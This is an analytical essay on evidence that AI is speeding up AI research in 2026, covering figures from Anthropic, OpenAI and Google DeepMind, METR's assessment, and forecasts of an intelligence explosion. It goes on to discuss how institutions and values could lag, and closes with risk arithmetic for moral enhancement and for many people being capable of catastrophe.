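In 2026 the leading AI companies began to publish figures on how much of their research AI does, and these rose steeply during the year. The best outside evidence suggests that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. That estimate is very uncertain, and Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. Nobody has shown that AI's help with its own development is already enough to keep progress accelerating without ever more staff and chips.

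### What the companies measured

Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's estimate that AI led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March. AI leads work when it completes it with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the estimate depends partly on how well those models judge it. AI wrote a few per cent of the code that Anthropic approved in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026.

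Anthropic also tested whether its AI model, Claude, could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Researchers spend much of their day making such choices. Claude's success rate rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post from September, gives figures on how much OpenAI's researchers use coding agents. Until June, the agents ran for fewer hours than the researchers worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher was using over $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest users over $7,000.

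Running time is a poor measure of results because it includes the hours agents spend on dead ends. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Researchers rarely used agents for high-level planning. Each researcher ran more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though they also had much more computing power. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these figures.

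Google DeepMind's figures were less dramatic. In October it reported no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in a November interview covered by The News International, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called self-improvement a major factor in recent gains. Both statements could be true if ideas are getting harder to find, because a company may then need a lot of help from AI just to keep up its old pace.

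### Why a large share of the work may bring a small gain in speed

Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, and AI can do 90 days' worth of it instantly. People still need 10 days for the rest, so the project goes ten times as fast. Better AI can't speed it up further unless it also takes over some of the human work. If AI is ten times as fast as people at its part, that part takes 9 days and the whole project takes 19, which is about five times as fast as people alone.

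Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The table shows the greatest speed-up possible when the rest of the work takes as long as before.

| Share of the work that AI does instantly | Greatest speed-up |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Most of the gain from automation comes when it is nearly complete. Automating the first half of the work only doubles the speed, while going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten. A small speed-up today is therefore a poor guide to what nearly complete automation would do.

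The share of code that AI writes is even less informative. If writing code takes 30 of the 100 days, and AI does 80% of that instantly, the project still takes 76 days. AI may also write code that nobody would have bothered to write before. If engineers wrote as much as ever and AI added four times as much, AI's share would be 80%, but none of the old work would go faster.

The 26% that Claude leads doesn't limit Anthropic's speed-up to 1.35 times, however, because Claude also helps people with much of the rest.

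### METR's study of Anthropic

A more direct approach is to measure how fast the models themselves improve. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to prepare the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on unreleased models, staffing and computing power.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The scores are from METR's main measure, an index that combines the results of many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.

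Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other companies, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

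METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It is confident that faster growth in computing power for training doesn't explain the change, though it thinks other factors probably contributed more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could help other AI developers. The redactions include METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause, so readers have to take the 80% figure on trust much more than the 1.9 figure.

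People who see only published models may also miss the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could suggest steady progress with one jump, when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared. He thinks the internal models rule out that interpretation. The acceleration surprised many researchers, including AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

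Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace due to AI as a warning threshold. In August the company told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR was allowed to read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and it included the caveat that the company might plausibly have exceeded that. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

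### How much faster would the researchers have to be?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates the gain in three steps. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence.

1. Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, the methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
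2. Finding better methods takes both researchers and experiments. If the two are equally important, the pace rises with the square root of research labour, so going two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. After several months of it, researchers may need to be about ten times as productive as they would be without AI.

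A tenfold gain would be like giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside the company, which would achieve more than hiring ten times as many people.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a similar gain of about 12 times. This only weakly supports the estimate of ten, because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic report in May, partly for relying on a small staff survey with questionable framing. The estimate also depends heavily on the result it starts from. If the pace rose by 1.4 times rather than 2, the first two steps imply that researchers became only about three times as productive.

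### What could slow the loop down?

Researchers have to test their ideas, and experiments on training methods can take a lot of computing power. If AI produced ten times as many ideas but a company could run no more experiments, most of the ideas would have to wait to be tested. How much this limits research depends on how well labour can replace computing power. If the two are equally important, as Cotra assumes, ten times as much labour with the same chips makes research about three times as fast. If every idea needs a fixed amount of testing, extra labour soon stops making research faster.

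Whitfill and Wu's data leave both possibilities open. Which one is right depends largely on whether experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that if they do, better software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion. More efficient algorithms wouldn't remove this limit, because companies would use the savings to train larger models, which would need larger experiments.

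But researchers can already predict some properties of large models from experiments on very small ones. AI could also reduce the number of experiments needed by choosing better ideas. In some situations, language models are already better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work.

Training data is another possible limit. The supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028, and people may struggle to produce useful examples for AI systems that outperform them. Companies increasingly have models attempt problems and learn from which attempts succeed. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result quickly. Much of AI research is similar, since an agent can change a program and test whether it runs faster. In biology, however, a laboratory result might take weeks.

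Some tasks may resist automation for a long time, and Amdahl's law shows that even a few could limit how much the whole process speeds up. Chan and colleagues cite a July 2026 paper by Tom Davidson and three other researchers, which found that sufficiently fast automation could in theory cause an explosion despite such tasks. The paper's model includes automated research on both hardware and software, so it doesn't show that software alone would be enough. There is little evidence about which tasks will remain difficult. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

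In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that recent progress in mathematics shows what to expect in AI development. He points out that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. Toby Ord has objected that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or discover profound new fields. Patel replies that AI companies mostly don't need AI to do this, because they want methods that work rather than deep theories. He suggests that researchers could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier by combining ideas they already had.

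The comparison with mathematics is weak in one respect: checking a proof takes little computing power, but a company may need to train a large model to find out whether a new method works. Even if Patel is right that AI will soon have plenty of good ideas, computing power could limit how many of them anyone can test.

Training time also limits the pace of development, since a company that needs three months for each new model can complete only four in succession per year. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much this would slow an intelligence explosion. Better software would help by reducing the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. If software became 32 times as efficient, a company could repeat a 90-day training run in under three days. Or it could train for 45 days and produce a model that would previously have needed 16 times the computing of the original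 run. Long training runs would therefore force companies to choose between faster cycles and larger improvements per cycle, but they wouldn't stop progress.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

AI can speed up research without causing an intelligence explosion. Companies are also adding staff and chips, and progress might slow if they stopped. Economists call the acceleration self-sustaining if better AI would keep progress speeding up even with no growth in staff and chips.

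The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) doubts that AI is close to this point. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He accepts that AI already helps improve AI, and he expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies. But he argues that progress gets harder, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that there are no signs of acceleration so far.

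Naam's chart of the loop's strength uses the model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists. Chan and colleagues cite the same paper for a more worrying conclusion, that the gains from AI have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but are probably approaching it. But two of its authors, writing for METR, call its estimates "very loose" and a first draft.

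The growth model from the previous section gives a rough check on Naam's estimate. In that model, acceleration sustains itself if c × r is above 1, where r is the returns to research effort and c measures how strongly research labour responds to better software. If the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself, c × r is between 0.1 and 0.2. With r at 1.4, each doubling of AI software quality would then make the research workforce only 5 to 10% more productive.

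Suppose the software doubled in quality five times over the past year, roughly twice the earlier pace. The table shows how strong the loop would be for different gains in researchers' productivity over that year.

| Researchers' productivity at the end of the year | c × r | How much stronger the loop would have to be |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as high | 0.16 | 6 times |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 3.6 times |
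| 3 times | 0.44 | 2.3 times |
| 10 times | 0.93 | 1.1 times |

On these assumptions, Naam's range implies that researchers became 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. That was a reasonable estimate from the public evidence, since technical workers in METR's spring survey typically said that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. But the estimate is hard to reconcile with METR's later conclusion that progress at Anthropic had doubled, mostly because of AI. If Cotra's figure of ten is right, the loop is already close to sustaining itself.

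Naam could still be right about the loop for a different reason. Ho and Whitfill's rough correction for a fixed supply of chips would lower r from 1.4 to about 0.5, and even a tenfold gain in productivity would then leave the loop three times too weak. But the loop may get stronger as AI takes over the last tasks that people do, because those tasks hold back everything else.

The philosopher David Thorstad criticised the idea of an intelligence explosion before any of these measurements existed. Companies could now use their own data to help test several of his objections, such as bottlenecks and the growing difficulty of finding ideas. His point about the burden of proof still applies. An intelligence explosion would require growth to keep accelerating until AI was far beyond human ability, and claiming that this will happen requires stronger evidence than a year of faster progress.

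Thorstad also argued that ability often rises much more slowly than the resources behind it. For example, exponential growth in computing power has produced only steady gains in chess. If general intelligence works the same way, AI software could become a thousand times as efficient without becoming nearly a thousand times as capable. An intelligence explosion would still be possible, because more efficient software would allow more copies of a good AI researcher to run on the same hardware, which could also speed up progress. But the explosion could be less extreme than the growth in efficiency suggests.

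### Current forecasts

Forecasters who have seen the same evidence still disagree by more than a decade. Cotra calculates that naively extrapolating the acceleration at Anthropic gives superintelligence within a year. Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly a couple of months, and to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away.

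Patel doesn't think today's models could automate all office work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he agrees with critics that the models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive.

The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend in Anthropic's figures and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that AI might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Such dates depend heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line from 1% in March to 26% in August reaches 50% of the work in January 2027 and 100% in November 2027. An S-shaped curve through the same two points passes 50% in October 2026. Both projections would be too early if the remaining tasks are the hardest.

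Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate from the length of tasks that AI can complete, and expect it to handle AI research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

In a debate on Patel's podcast in late November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a much later date, with a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on the AI blog Interconnects, also predicts major social disruption within a few years, but with friction keeping progress closer to linear than exponential.

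The economics writer Noah Smith, who published Naam's article on his blog, is agnostic about whether an intelligence explosion will happen. He expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike to us either way. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), he doubts that debates about AI safety should focus on an explosion.

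## Why might values and institutions fall behind?

The third step of the argument is that the change would outrun human values and institutions. This step assumes that AI would accelerate research much more than it accelerates the ways in which people debate, agree on and carry out decisions. If parliaments and courts sped up as much as laboratories, nothing would fall behind, however fast progress was. In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic warned in *When AI builds itself* that AI able to design its own successor "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

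The case that civilisation could fall behind is strongest for institutions that work to fixed timetables and for defences that depend on physical work. It is less clear for values, because people disagree about which changes would be losses.

### Three older ideas

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn described what he called cultural lag. Material conditions, such as tools and factories, change before the laws, customs and beliefs that help people live with them, and the two fit badly in the meantime.

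Ogburn's main example was industrial accidents. When people worked with simple tools, accidents were few, and an injured worker could sue a negligent employer. Railways and factories made accidents common, but the law made it very hard for injured workers to win their cases. An employer could avoid paying by showing that the worker had accepted the risk by taking the job, had been partly careless, or had been hurt by a fellow worker's mistake. Ogburn judged that by some point between 1850 and 1870 the United States needed laws guaranteeing compensation. Most states didn't have them until about 1915, a lag he put at roughly half a century. He estimated that about 300,000 men died in industrial accidents between 1870 and 1910, and thought that earlier laws would have prevented some of these deaths by making accidents expensive for employers.

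Measuring a lag requires deciding what an institution should have done, and when. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a history of the idea, recounts that critics called it subjective, and that the idea let social scientists appear impartial while they took sides. Ogburn's starting date is an example of the difficulty, because accidents increased gradually and the need for a new law depended on his view that industry should bear part of the cost. But Germany passed a compensation law in the 1880s, so a faster response was at least possible.

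Lawyers use the term "pacing problem" for the gap that opens when technology develops faster than legislation, regulation and court decisions. Some new products then fall under outdated rules and others under none. In 2008 opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, asked the European Court of Human Rights to block its start-up because they feared it could destroy the Earth. The court refused to delay the experiment, and a spokesperson reportedly said that a decision on the merits could take several years.

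Acting earlier may not solve the problem, for a reason David Collingridge gave in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can control it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the effects become clear only as people build the technology, use it widely and come to rely on it.

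Collingridge suggested ways to make mistakes easier to correct, such as keeping several technical options open and preferring many small installations to a few huge ones. But people still need time to notice a mistake. Suppose a product's harms show up only after five years of use. If the product takes 30 years to spread, few people will depend on it by then and society can still change course, but if it spreads in five, almost everyone will depend on it by the time the harms appear.

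### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse apply this worry to AI. They ask readers to imagine that all the discoveries, inventions and political changes of 1925 to 2025 had happened in the ten years after 1925. People would have walked on the moon by mid-1929. The first atomic bomb test would have taken place about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Second World War would have lasted about seven months.

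If events had moved ten times faster, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later reflected that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a course "quite different and filled with far more risks".

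If Kennedy and his advisers had also thought ten times as fast, they would presumably have reached the same decision. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore add a second thought experiment, about what they call asymmetric acceleration. In it, technology changes as it did between 1925 and 2025, but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day, so people have to make the same decisions with a tenth of the time to think about them.

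"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", a paper from March 2025, takes the risk of values and institutions falling behind seriously because AI research effort is growing so quickly. It estimated that human research effort was growing by about 4% a year and AI research effort by a factor of 25, based on 2.5 times as much computing power for running models and a tenfold gain in efficiency. If human and AI effort were equal at the start of a year, the total would be 13 times as large by the end. Human effort alone would take about 65 years to grow that much.

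Thirteen times the effort would speed up progress by less than 13 times, because ideas get harder to find and many experiments take time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up a great deal, and particle physics and drug development much less. They still think advanced AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years.

If the world changed ten times faster than it does now, 18 months would bring as much change as 15 years do today. A law that took 18 months to come into force would then be like one written in 2011 that took effect only now.

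That figure assumes that progress is already ten times as fast when work on the law begins. The earlier example from Chan and colleagues starts at today's pace and accelerates, with AI software making about three and a half years' worth of progress in the first 17 months. Legislators who waited a year would therefore be much further behind than those who started at the beginning.

Some delays are also easier to shorten than others. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the American drug regulator met to discuss Pfizer's Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. They suggest that the delay was partly due to a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. A government can change a rule like that. Shortening a public consultation or a term of office would do more harm, because people use that time to object or to judge how well someone has governed.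 The time people need to understand something new is even harder to reduce.

Values and institutions would fall less far behind if people themselves became more intelligent. Drugs or genes that improved reasoning could help judges and legislators as well as inventors. AI, however, could speed up research while people outside research thought no faster than before.

### Could superintelligence solve these problems for us?

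Some people would reply that only alignment needs attention now. If superintelligent AI turns out misaligned, other preparations will be useless, and if it is aligned, it can solve the remaining problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems but not for others:

| Problem | Can it wait for superintelligence? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Finding new drugs | Mostly | AI would soon do far more than people could do beforehand |
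| Nanotechnology | Mostly | It would probably arrive late in the explosion |
| Settling other star systems | If a treaty prevents an early start | AI could then advise on how to share them out |
| Persuasion by AI | No | It could damage public debate before AI can help to govern it |
| People using AI to seize power | No | They might need only moderately advanced AI, and would then control its successors |
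| Agreements to share power | No | Whoever wins the race would have little reason to agree afterwards |

The last row depends on uncertainty about who will win. Suppose a country thinks it has a 20% chance of ending up with all the world's power and resources, and an 80% chance of getting nothing. It would probably prefer a guaranteed 20% share, because losing everything would be so bad. Rivals could therefore all gain by agreeing in advance to share. But the winner might be strong enough to break its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible would be very difficult, though they think AI might help.

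Other opportunities disappear because early decisions last. The most recent major treaty on outer space has been in force almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, so a new one could still apply during an intelligence explosion. Elected politicians also usually hold office for years, and those in power when superintelligence arrives will decide how to use it.

Governments also may not take good advice even when it is available. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in 2025 that British and American civil servants doing sensitive work couldn't easily use the best public models. Politicians often choose advisers for their loyalty, and might prefer an AI that agrees with them. Even an aligned AI might serve its developers or users at the public's expense.

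How much people should do beforehand therefore depends on the order in which AI gains its abilities, which is hard to predict. If AI became good at improving public debate before it became good at manipulating people, persuasion could move into the "mostly" group.

### Attack and defence

Society would also have trouble keeping up if AI accelerated attacks more than defences. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, transport it and give it to each recipient.

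Suppose designing a pathogen or a vaccine takes a year, and producing the vaccine and giving it to everyone takes another year. If AI cut the design time to a week, an attacker would need one week instead of 52. The defenders would need 53 weeks instead of 104, so they would be only about twice as fast, as Amdahl's law predicts.

The attack is harder than the example suggests, because an attacker also has to make the virus in a laboratory. But the attacker has to make it only once, whereas defenders have to vaccinate each person separately. The defenders' best option is to do the physical work beforehand. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest stockpiling protective equipment, installing germ-killing ultraviolet lights indoors, and building systems to detect new diseases.

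Chan and colleagues think attack and defence could keep pace with each other in computer security, because both are mostly digital. An AI that can find a flaw in a program can often help repair it. But the organisations that use the program may take weeks to install the repair, and an attacker can exploit the flaw at any one that hasn't.

The order in which abilities arrive also matters. Chan and colleagues warn that models that can help with biological attacks might appear before adequate safeguards against misuse. But AI could also become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics, long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond.

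### What would it mean for values to fall behind?

An institution falls behind when it acts too late. Values have no deadline, but they could go wrong in at least three ways: they might give no guidance on a new question, change without anyone thinking about it, or become fixed too early.

Guidance is missing, for example, on how to treat digital minds, a problem MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss. Nobody knows what makes a being conscious, so companies may create vast numbers of AI systems without knowing whether they can suffer. Even if scientists found out, familiar moral rules would be hard to apply. Most people think killing is wrong, but it is unclear what death would mean for a program that somebody can copy, switch off and later restore with its memories intact. The rule that every adult gets one vote is widely accepted, but extending it to every copy of a program would give most of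 the power to whichever programs copied themselves fastest.

Companies would also have a financial interest in whether people think AI systems have feelings. Those selling artificial companions would want their products to act as if they did, while others might train their systems to deny it.

The loss in this case would be the harm done before people found out whether AI systems can suffer, even if nobody's values had got worse. People could recognise that harm by standards they already hold. Most would agree that making billions of AI systems miserable is terrible if those systems can suffer, and people might regret having given them political rights if they can't.

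Unreflective change is harder to judge. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how people might gradually hand over parts of government, culture and the economy to AI because it does the work better and anyone who refused would lose out to competitors. Each decision would be voluntary, but together they could wear away human influence and other things people care about. Harmful ideas might also spread more easily, because AI could search systematically for their most contagious versions. One such idea, belief in witches, led to tens of thousands of executions in early modern Europe.

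However, not every change in values is a loss. Over the past century, more people came to support women's rights and the independence of colonies. Many people now call this progress, but they are judging it by values that the change helped to produce, and some people in 1925 would have called it a decline.

A fairer test might be whether people who held the old values would accept the new ones if they understood the facts and nobody manipulated them. Changes that come from argument and experience could pass, while those that come from addiction or commercial pressure probably wouldn't. Speed matters because this kind of reflection takes time. But the test isn't neutral either, because someone who values tradition or obedience may not accept that reflection should decide which values to hold. People who start from different values may also think carefully and still disagree.

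The opposite danger is lock-in, in which values stop changing. A ruler normally depends on supporters, who may change their minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that AI soldiers and officials could be permanently loyal, and that a regime could copy its values exactly from one generation of machines to the next. Two countries might also build machines to enforce a treaty forever, even if both came to regret it. Advances in neuroscience might let parents make their children's religious beliefs almost impossible to change.

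People who locked in their values would succeed by their own standards, but people with other values would lose immediately, and later generations might be unable to correct mistakes. In 1825 slavery was still legal in half of the American states and in much of the British Empire. If a government had been able to make its values permanent that year, the abolitionists might never have won. Even people who want their own values to last have a reason to worry about lock-in, because they may be wrong about something.

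Protecting values from erosion can cause lock-in. A constitution that guaranteed human control of government would have to be hard to change, or competition might soon weaken it. But any mistake in it would then also be hard to correct.

### Will slow adoption give society time?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that society will face such rapid change at all. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that what AI can do and how it affects the world are separate matters. *Lab vs. Life*, a discussion of the essay, lists four stages between them:

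1. Invention: researchers develop new AI methods.
2. Innovation: companies turn the methods into useful products.
3. Adoption: people and organisations decide to use the products.
4. Diffusion: organisations, laws and social norms change to make good use of them.

Each stage has its own speed limit. Narayanan told the publisher Tim O'Reilly that adoption depends on how quickly people can change their behaviour and on organisations working out new business models. In slides based on the essay, he expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". On this view, laws and norms would not fall behind, because they would have to change before most of the effects could happen. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) stresses that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

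Recent evidence suggests that companies and everyday life are changing more slowly than AI is improving. Gordon (2026), in *The paradox at the core of the AI revolution*, reports that almost 90% of companies use AI but just 6% see results, and blames the way companies are organised. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, calls AI "still a rounding error in everyday life" and thinks the revolution could take a century. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before is consistent with this, because it concerns invention rather than wider change. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* also distinguishes between the two, and suggests that better models will probably remove fewer of the barriers to wider change than people often assume.

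Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform every hospital and school within a few years, but it is less reassuring about dangers that require only a few adopters. A criminal gang or an army could use a new model before most companies had worked out what to do with it. If governments and hospitals adopt AI slowly, they will also be slow to use it for defence. AI companies have adopted it very quickly, and they can use it to develop better AI without waiting for anyone else to adopt it.

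Adoption may also speed up as AI improves. Many companies get little from today's systems because using them requires reorganising work. An AI that could do a whole job, taking instructions by e-mail like a remote employee, would require much less reorganisation.

### Societies have adapted before

Earlier accelerations did not destroy civilisation. MacAskill and Moorhouse grant that the world came out of the chaos and tragedy of the last century richer, freer and more knowledgeable. Institutions can also change quickly once people agree on what to do. In Ogburn's example, workers' compensation laws came into force in 42 of the 48 American states between 1910 and 1921.

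But it took decades and many accidents to reach that agreement. Societies have usually learned to manage new technologies through trial and error, which is too slow if the technology has changed again by the time anyone understands the error. It also doesn't work for mistakes that nobody can recover from. The Cold War ended without a nuclear war, but there were several close calls, so that outcome doesn't show that the risk was small.

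Past changes were also spread over generations. People who had grown up with cars or computers gradually took over from people who hadn't. If a century of change happened in a decade, mostly the same people would be in charge throughout, and they would have to keep relearning how the world worked.

### Can AI speed up deliberation too?

The acceleration would be less uneven if AI also helped people make decisions. Chan and colleagues mention an experiment reported in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained an AI system to mediate in small groups whose members disagreed about political questions. Each member wrote down an opinion, and the AI drafted statements that the whole group might accept. The members ranked and criticised the drafts, and the AI revised them.

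In the study of 5,734 people, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, only slightly more than the 50% expected if the two were equally good. The larger benefit might be that AI could mediate between thousands of groups at once, which would take far too many human mediators.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted a couple of months. They also imagine AI negotiators that exchange secret information, work out a deal and then forget everything else. This could help rival countries that would both benefit from an agreement but don't want to reveal their weaknesses. More speculatively, Chan and colleagues suggest that AI could speed up work on brain-computer interfaces that let people think and coordinate much faster.

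Amdahl's law limits these gains as well. Suppose a law takes 18 months, with six for research and drafting and 12 for public debate, votes and giving businesses time to prepare. If AI did the research and drafting instantly, the law would still take a year. If change were ten times faster than today, the law would come into force after ten years' worth of change at today's pace, instead of 15.

To keep up fully, the whole process would have to take less than eight weeks. AI could probably draft and analyse laws that quickly, but most citizens would have little chance to understand or oppose them. People might then let AI systems debate and decide for them, the kind of gradual handover that MacAskill and Moorhouse fear would erode human influence.

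Governments could save time by preparing measures in advance and activating them when evidence of benefits or dangers appears, as Chan and colleagues recommend. But governments would then have to write the measures before they knew much about the harms, the difficulty Collingridge described.

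## Would smarter people be more dangerous?

If cognitive enhancement ever worked well, it could produce better judges and legislators, but also more capable terrorists. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that such enhancement would make humanity more likely to destroy itself unless people also became morally better. They developed the argument in a 2012 book, *Unfit for the Future*. Few of their critics deny that technology may let a handful of people do enormous damage. The two sides disagree mainly about whether cleverer people would add to the danger or help prevent it, and whether anyone knows how to make people morally better.

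Moral enhancement means improving people's moral motivation or judgement. Some proposals would do this by biological means. Teaching children to consider others is a form of moral enhancement, and a pill that made adults less selfish would be too.

### The argument step by step

The philosopher John Harris, one of the sharpest critics of the 2008 paper, quotes its five main claims in full. In shortened form, Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, gives them as follows:

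1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress puts weapons of mass destruction within reach of small groups and even individuals, and cognitive enhancement would speed it up.
3. In a population as large as the world's, a few people are bound to want to use such weapons, unless moral enhancement is very widespread.
4. Moral enhancement on that scale is not possible now and probably won't be soon.
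5. Until it is, scientific progress is in one respect a change for the worse, and cognitive enhancement adds to the harm.

Persson and Savulescu conclude that research on moral enhancement is urgent. They think moral enhancement should be compulsory if a safe and effective method ever appears.

The book describes a second danger, from ordinary people who mean no harm. *Unfit for the future*, a summary of the book (Savulescu and Persson, 2012), explains that human morality evolved in groups of about 150 people at most. We care most about the near future and the people close to us, and feel less responsible for harm that we cause together with many others. This morality was good enough for a village but works badly for climate change, to which billions of people each contribute an amount too small to notice.

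They don't expect democracy to make up for this. If each voter is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large electorate is almost certain to be right. With 10,001 voters who decide independently and are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if a bias towards the near future lowers each voter's chance of being right to 49%, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time.

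### The arithmetic of many capable people

Nobody knows how likely a person with the means to cause a catastrophe is to do it. Suppose the chance is one in a million per year. If N people have the means, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is:

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^N

| People able to cause a catastrophe | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
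| 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |

The last row describes the kind of world that Persson and Savulescu (2011) fear in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*. They expect that many more people, "perhaps millions", will become able this century to destroy life on Earth through biological weapons, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence or cyberterrorism.

The risk in the table would be the same if only a few people were dangerous. If 100 of the million people each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and the rest had none, the yearly risk would still be 63%. But the table does assume that the people who gain the means are as dangerous as the average person. Trained biologists might be less dangerous, because few people spend ten years studying in order to commit mass murder.

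It also assumes that people act independently, but a war or a new ideology might make many people dangerous at once. Suppose the chance per person were ten in a million in one year out of ten, and zero in the other nine. The average would be the same, but with a million capable people the yearly risk would be about 10% instead of 63%, because the attacks would all come in the same years.

Most importantly, the one-in-a-million figure includes the chance that an attack succeeds, so the table assumes that defences never improve. If better defences made success ten times less likely each time the number of capable people grew tenfold, the risk would hardly change.

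As a rough check, if a million people had been this dangerous for the past ten years, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe would have been about one in 22,000. No individual or small group has killed millions of people with such a weapon, so either far fewer people have the means or the chance per person is much lower.

### Is it easier to do harm than good?

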